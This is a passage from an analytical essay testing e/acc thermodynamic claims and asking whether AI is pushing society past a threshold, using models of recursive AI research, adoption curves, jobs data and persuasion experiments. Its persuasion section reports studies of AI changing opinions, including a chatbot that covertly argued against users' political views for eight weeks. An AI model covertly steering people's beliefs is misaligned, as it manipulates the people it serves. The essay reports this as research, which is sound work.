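Each Δ is the value for outcome 1 minus the value for outcome 2. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, and R is the probability of returning from the outcome to the start. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for variation in that heat.

The outcome that releases more heat can therefore still be less likely, if the other terms outweigh the difference in heat. Suppose outcome 1 releases 20 units more heat, but its ln R is lower by 25 because it is much harder to reach. If the remaining terms are equal, ln(P₁/P₂) is −5, and outcome 1 is about 150 times less likely than outcome 2.

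Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that finding the probabilities of reversal requires knowing every transition the system could make, so researchers "may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". They still argue that systems generally tend towards states that absorb and release energy reliably. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes the link between this idea and real physical systems as still somewhat controversial.

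Living things do not always become more efficient as they release more heat. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. In a model fitted to experiments, kinesin becomes more efficient as the concentration of its fuel rises to about 3.5 millimolar. Above that concentration, it releases more heat but becomes less efficient.

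The prediction is weaker still for a whole society. A 100-megawatt data centre turns all its electricity into heat, but so would a warehouse of electric heaters drawing the same power, so heat output gives no reason to expect the data centre rather than the heaters. The forum essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes a similar point about planets. Sunlight that reaches the Earth ends up as heat whether it falls on forest or bare soil, and Mercury receives roughly as much total solar energy as the Earth but has no life. The essay adds that England's theory requires an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source.

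Supporters of e/acc could reply that they mean only a very long-run tendency, and that life and human energy use have grown. But we have observed this growth on only one planet, and biology and economics already explain much of it. To test the thermodynamic account, someone would have to use it to predict a specific quantity, such as a country's energy use in 2040, and see whether the prediction is more accurate than extending the existing trend.

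Even a correct prediction would not show that the outcome is good. Many infants died in every society before modern medicine, yet nobody thinks doctors should have accepted this. People need a reason to allow a future they could prevent, and an inevitable one does not need their help. Increasing entropy is a poor reason. The forum essay's calculation shows that dropping matter into a large black hole creates far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria, so anyone trying to maximize entropy would prefer black holes to civilizations.

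Jezos and bayeslord could instead start from the premise that intelligence and consciousness are valuable. Many people would accept this premise, but it comes from ethics and raises the question of whether future AI systems will be conscious. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses the worry that they won't be, arguing that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. England's equation has no term for consciousness, and the text includes no measurement of such a disadvantage. Its case for markets over central control is more substantial. Regulators work with simplified models of society, and competition can reveal uses for a technology that no official foresaw. But these are claims about institutions, and testing them requires evidence about how markets and regulators have performed.

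## Whether AI is pushing society through a threshold

People who say AI is pushing society through a threshold may mean that AI is speeding up its own development, spreading through workplaces, or changing what people think. The first claim is the easiest to examine because economists have written it as an equation.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and choose what to try next. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The same kind of loop already existed in chip design. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better computer chips also run better tools for designing chips. The effect of the AI loop depends on how strong it is.

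Let R be the total research effort so far, and suppose software quality equals R^r. Quality could mean, for example, how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. The exponent r is called the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles quality, and if r is 0.5, it raises quality by only 41%. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research on those chips, so

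dR/dt = kR^r.

In units where k = 1 and R starts at 1, the solution for any r other than 1 satisfies R^(1−r) = 1 − (r − 1)t. At r = 1.2 this gives R = (1 − 0.2t)^−5, which becomes infinite at t = 5. At r = 0.8 it gives R = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

| Time | R at r = 0.8 | R at r = 1 | R at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
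| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The threshold is at r = 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes 11% less time than the one before, while at r = 0.8 it takes 19% more. This is a true threshold caused by feedback, but it is not a collective transition, because the equation tracks a single total rather than many interacting parts. It doesn't define a universality class either, because the exponent with which R diverges, 1/(r − 1), changes with the strength of the feedback, from 5 at r = 1.2 to 2.5 at r = 1.4.

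Crossing this threshold would not look sudden, and someone watching AI improve could easily miss it. By t = 3, R has grown 18-fold if r is 0.98 and 22-fold if r is 1.02, but R becomes infinite only in the second case, at t = 50.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses an earlier estimate of about 1.25 for software such as chess programs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats runaway growth as plausible but the evidence as inconclusive.

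The estimates could be too high because computing power grew quickly over the same period. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps far more in large training runs than in small ones, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to more computing power. The estimates could also be too low, since most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting researchers who published papers, which could bias the result either way.

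Chan and colleagues put the average of the three estimates into a slightly more general equation and calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Under the same equation, quality would become infinite less than two months later. They acknowledge that this can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. So r must eventually fall below 1, but the equation doesn't show when.

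### Earlier forecasts of infinity

Scientists have fitted similar equations to human history. In *Doomsday*, published in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed that a larger population is better at overcoming natural limits, and so grows faster. Their fit to about two thousand years of estimates was

world population = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − year)^0.99.

This becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

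The formula's estimates stayed within about 12% of the actual population until 2000, even though population growth had been slowing since around 1970. In 2000 it implied growth of 3.7% a year, while the actual rate was about 1.3%. Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the failure much earlier. The loop broke because people had fewer children as they became richer and better educated, so better technology no longer produced faster population growth.

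Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whose model of market crashes uses similar mathematics, tried again in 2001 with population, economic output and stock indices. They put the critical time at 2052, give or take ten years, and expected growth to change in kind then instead of literally becoming infinite. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted world output over 12,000 years with an equation that allows for chance, and got a median date of 2047. But population growth has fallen below 1% a year, and world output has grown more slowly since the 1970s than such curves imply.

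AI could repair the broken link, because a company can copy a program much faster than people can raise children. But computing power could then limit research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and 1% more AI labour produces only *a*% more useful research. The equation becomes dR/dt = kR^(ar), and the threshold moves to *r* = 1/*a*. If *a* is 0.6, *r* must exceed 1.67, which is more than the average of about 1.4 that Chan and colleagues used.

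Nobody knows the true value of a. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in large models. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models to some extent, and AI might help them do it better.

### Has AI research crossed the threshold?

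AI does not yet do all AI research, so the question now is whether it helps enough to sustain the acceleration without more people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much help that would take. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. In past data, making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points. They assume that r is about 1, since algorithms' efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must then increase research effort by 1%, so a full point must increase it by about 15%.

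Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Engineers whom Anthropic surveyed in 2026 said that its AI made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points produced the whole gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and conclude that the loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

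However, an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest one. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero, the most recent gains were about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. If the engineers were really only twice as productive, the same calculation gives 9%. The threshold is also uncertain, and would be only 8% if r were 1.9, the highest of the central estimates. So the published numbers are compatible with recent gains being either above or below the threshold.

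METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining whether AI research and development was accelerating. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most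 informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports this redaction and adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the pace has doubled, the loop may still be below the threshold. Suppose r is 0.8 and new tools double everyone's research effort once. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast, then slows, returning to its earlier pace only when software is 16 times better. For a year or two, this could look much like the start of an explosion.

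The share of research that AI leads is also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and people spent the time they saved on the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. At a share of 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90%, ten times as fast. A steady rise in the share can therefore produce a small speed-up at first and a very large one later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also tracks how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The second of these bears more directly on the value of a.

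Counting code can exaggerate how much AI raises researchers' productivity. METR (2026) calculated in a July note that if coding once took half of researchers' time, eight times as much code would make them about 2.8 times as productive. The figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up less important code, and it could be lower still if AI writes longer programs.

Companies' safety policies also use the word "threshold", but for a level of capability or progress that the company has chosen as a trigger for action. Crossing one doesn't mean that r exceeds 1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, while agreeing that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

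A self-sustaining loop in AI research would not necessarily spread to the rest of society. Cunningham and colleagues think such a loop is more likely at first for narrow abilities, such as optimizing code, where a computer can check the result. Those gains can run out. If two parts of a program use equal resources and AI reduces one part's use to zero, the total only halves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

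For Anthropic, there is fairly good evidence of a sudden change, because METR named a quantity, measured it and compared its growth with the earlier rate. It is still unclear whether feedback has carried AI research past a threshold. To find out, researchers need to measure r with computing power held fixed, and how much each gain in capability speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. They admit this would be expensive, but companies could make it cheaper by varying the amount of AI labour instead.

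*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, after OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had released his company's. Loss falls when developers add chips or improve software, so r can't be estimated from these curves alone. The curves also leave out the later training that teaches models to solve problems. Pachocki proposed that companies use such measures to set common limits on how fast they advance. If they did, the decisions of a few companies could matter more than the value of r.

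### Businesses and jobs

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Anyone who claims adoption has passed a tipping point therefore needs to specify which kind of use they mean.

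An ordinary S-curve could produce dramatic headlines in the next few years without any threshold. If the ratio of businesses that use AI to those that don't grew by 50% a year, the share using it would rise from 25% to 33%, 43%, 53% and 63% over four years. The curve is steepest near 50%, but the growth process doesn't change there.

The difference between an S-curve and a threshold is easy to see in two equations for the share of users, x:

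S-curve: dx/dt = gx(1 − x)

Threshold: dx/dt = gx(1 − x)(x − c).

Under the second rule, with c = 0.2, a share of 25% grows to 100% but a share of 15% shrinks to zero. A survey that finds 25% today fits both rules. Researchers could tell the rules apart by looking for industries or regions where firms tried AI and then gave it up because too few of their suppliers and customers used it.

Competition is a plausible source of feedback, because if firms that use AI become much more profitable, their rivals have to adopt it too. So far this feedback looks weak. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Both surveys rely on managers'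 judgments, and the second covers a period that began when AI was much weaker.

Investment has changed much faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that private investment in AI grew by 127.5% in 2025. This sudden growth may feed on itself, since money for chips and staff leads to better models, which attract more money. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors fund most of AI companies' spending because they expect future returns, so this loop could weaken if investors lost confidence, even if the technology kept improving.

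Employment data show a gradual change. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or roughly 16,000 a month, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report mentions AI as a possible cause. Other possible causes are higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom, both of which affected many employers at once. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

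The report attributes the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs. A sudden cut in hiring can reduce employment gradually. If 1% of a firm's staff leave each month and the firm suddenly starts to replace only half of them, monthly hires fall by half at once, but the workforce shrinks by only about 6% in a year. Researchers looking for a sudden change should therefore study hiring for particular jobs as well as total employment.

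Reduced hiring could also make the change hard to reverse. A firm that stops training junior lawyers will have fewer experienced ones in ten years, and might then depend on AI even if it became more expensive. That would be hysteresis, but it is only a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to find firms that lost cheap access to AI and see whether they returned to their old way of working.

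So far the figures fit gradual adoption, and nobody has identified a threshold caused by feedback. Showing one would take data on the same firms over several years, including what they pay for AI, which tasks they use it for and whom they trade with. Better still, researchers could offer a discount on AI tools to randomly chosen firms and check whether their competitors and suppliers, who got no discount, then adopted AI sooner.

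### Persuasion and contagion

AI can change people's opinions in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

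| Persuader | Shift compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had researched the topics for about eight hours each. Much of AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Its average reply had 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

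The effect can be much smaller outside conversations meant to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect on a whole country would therefore depend heavily on how many people have such conversations, and on whether rival campaigns use AI to push in opposite directions.

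These are effects on individuals, which change the bias h in the two-opinion equation. A large change in h could change poll results quickly without the social influence that a collective transition requires.

If people do influence one another, the total shift is larger than the direct one. Suppose a group is near an even split, β is below 1, and a small push would move the lead by d if everyone else's opinions stayed fixed. When those opinions also respond, the lead moves by d/(1 − β), which is 2d at β = 0.5.

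Researchers could measure this by letting an AI talk to half the people in some communities and to nobody in others. Suppose the direct effect is 10 points. If people don't influence one another, those who talked to the AI move by 10 points and their neighbours don't move. At β = 0.5, the equation predicts a move of 15 points for those who talked to the AI and 5 for their neighbours. The researchers would have to wait long enough for people to talk to one another, and check that the neighbours hadn't used the AI. They could then repeat the test in communities of different sizes, assigning different shares of people to talk to the AI, to see whether a small increase in that share ever overturns a majority.
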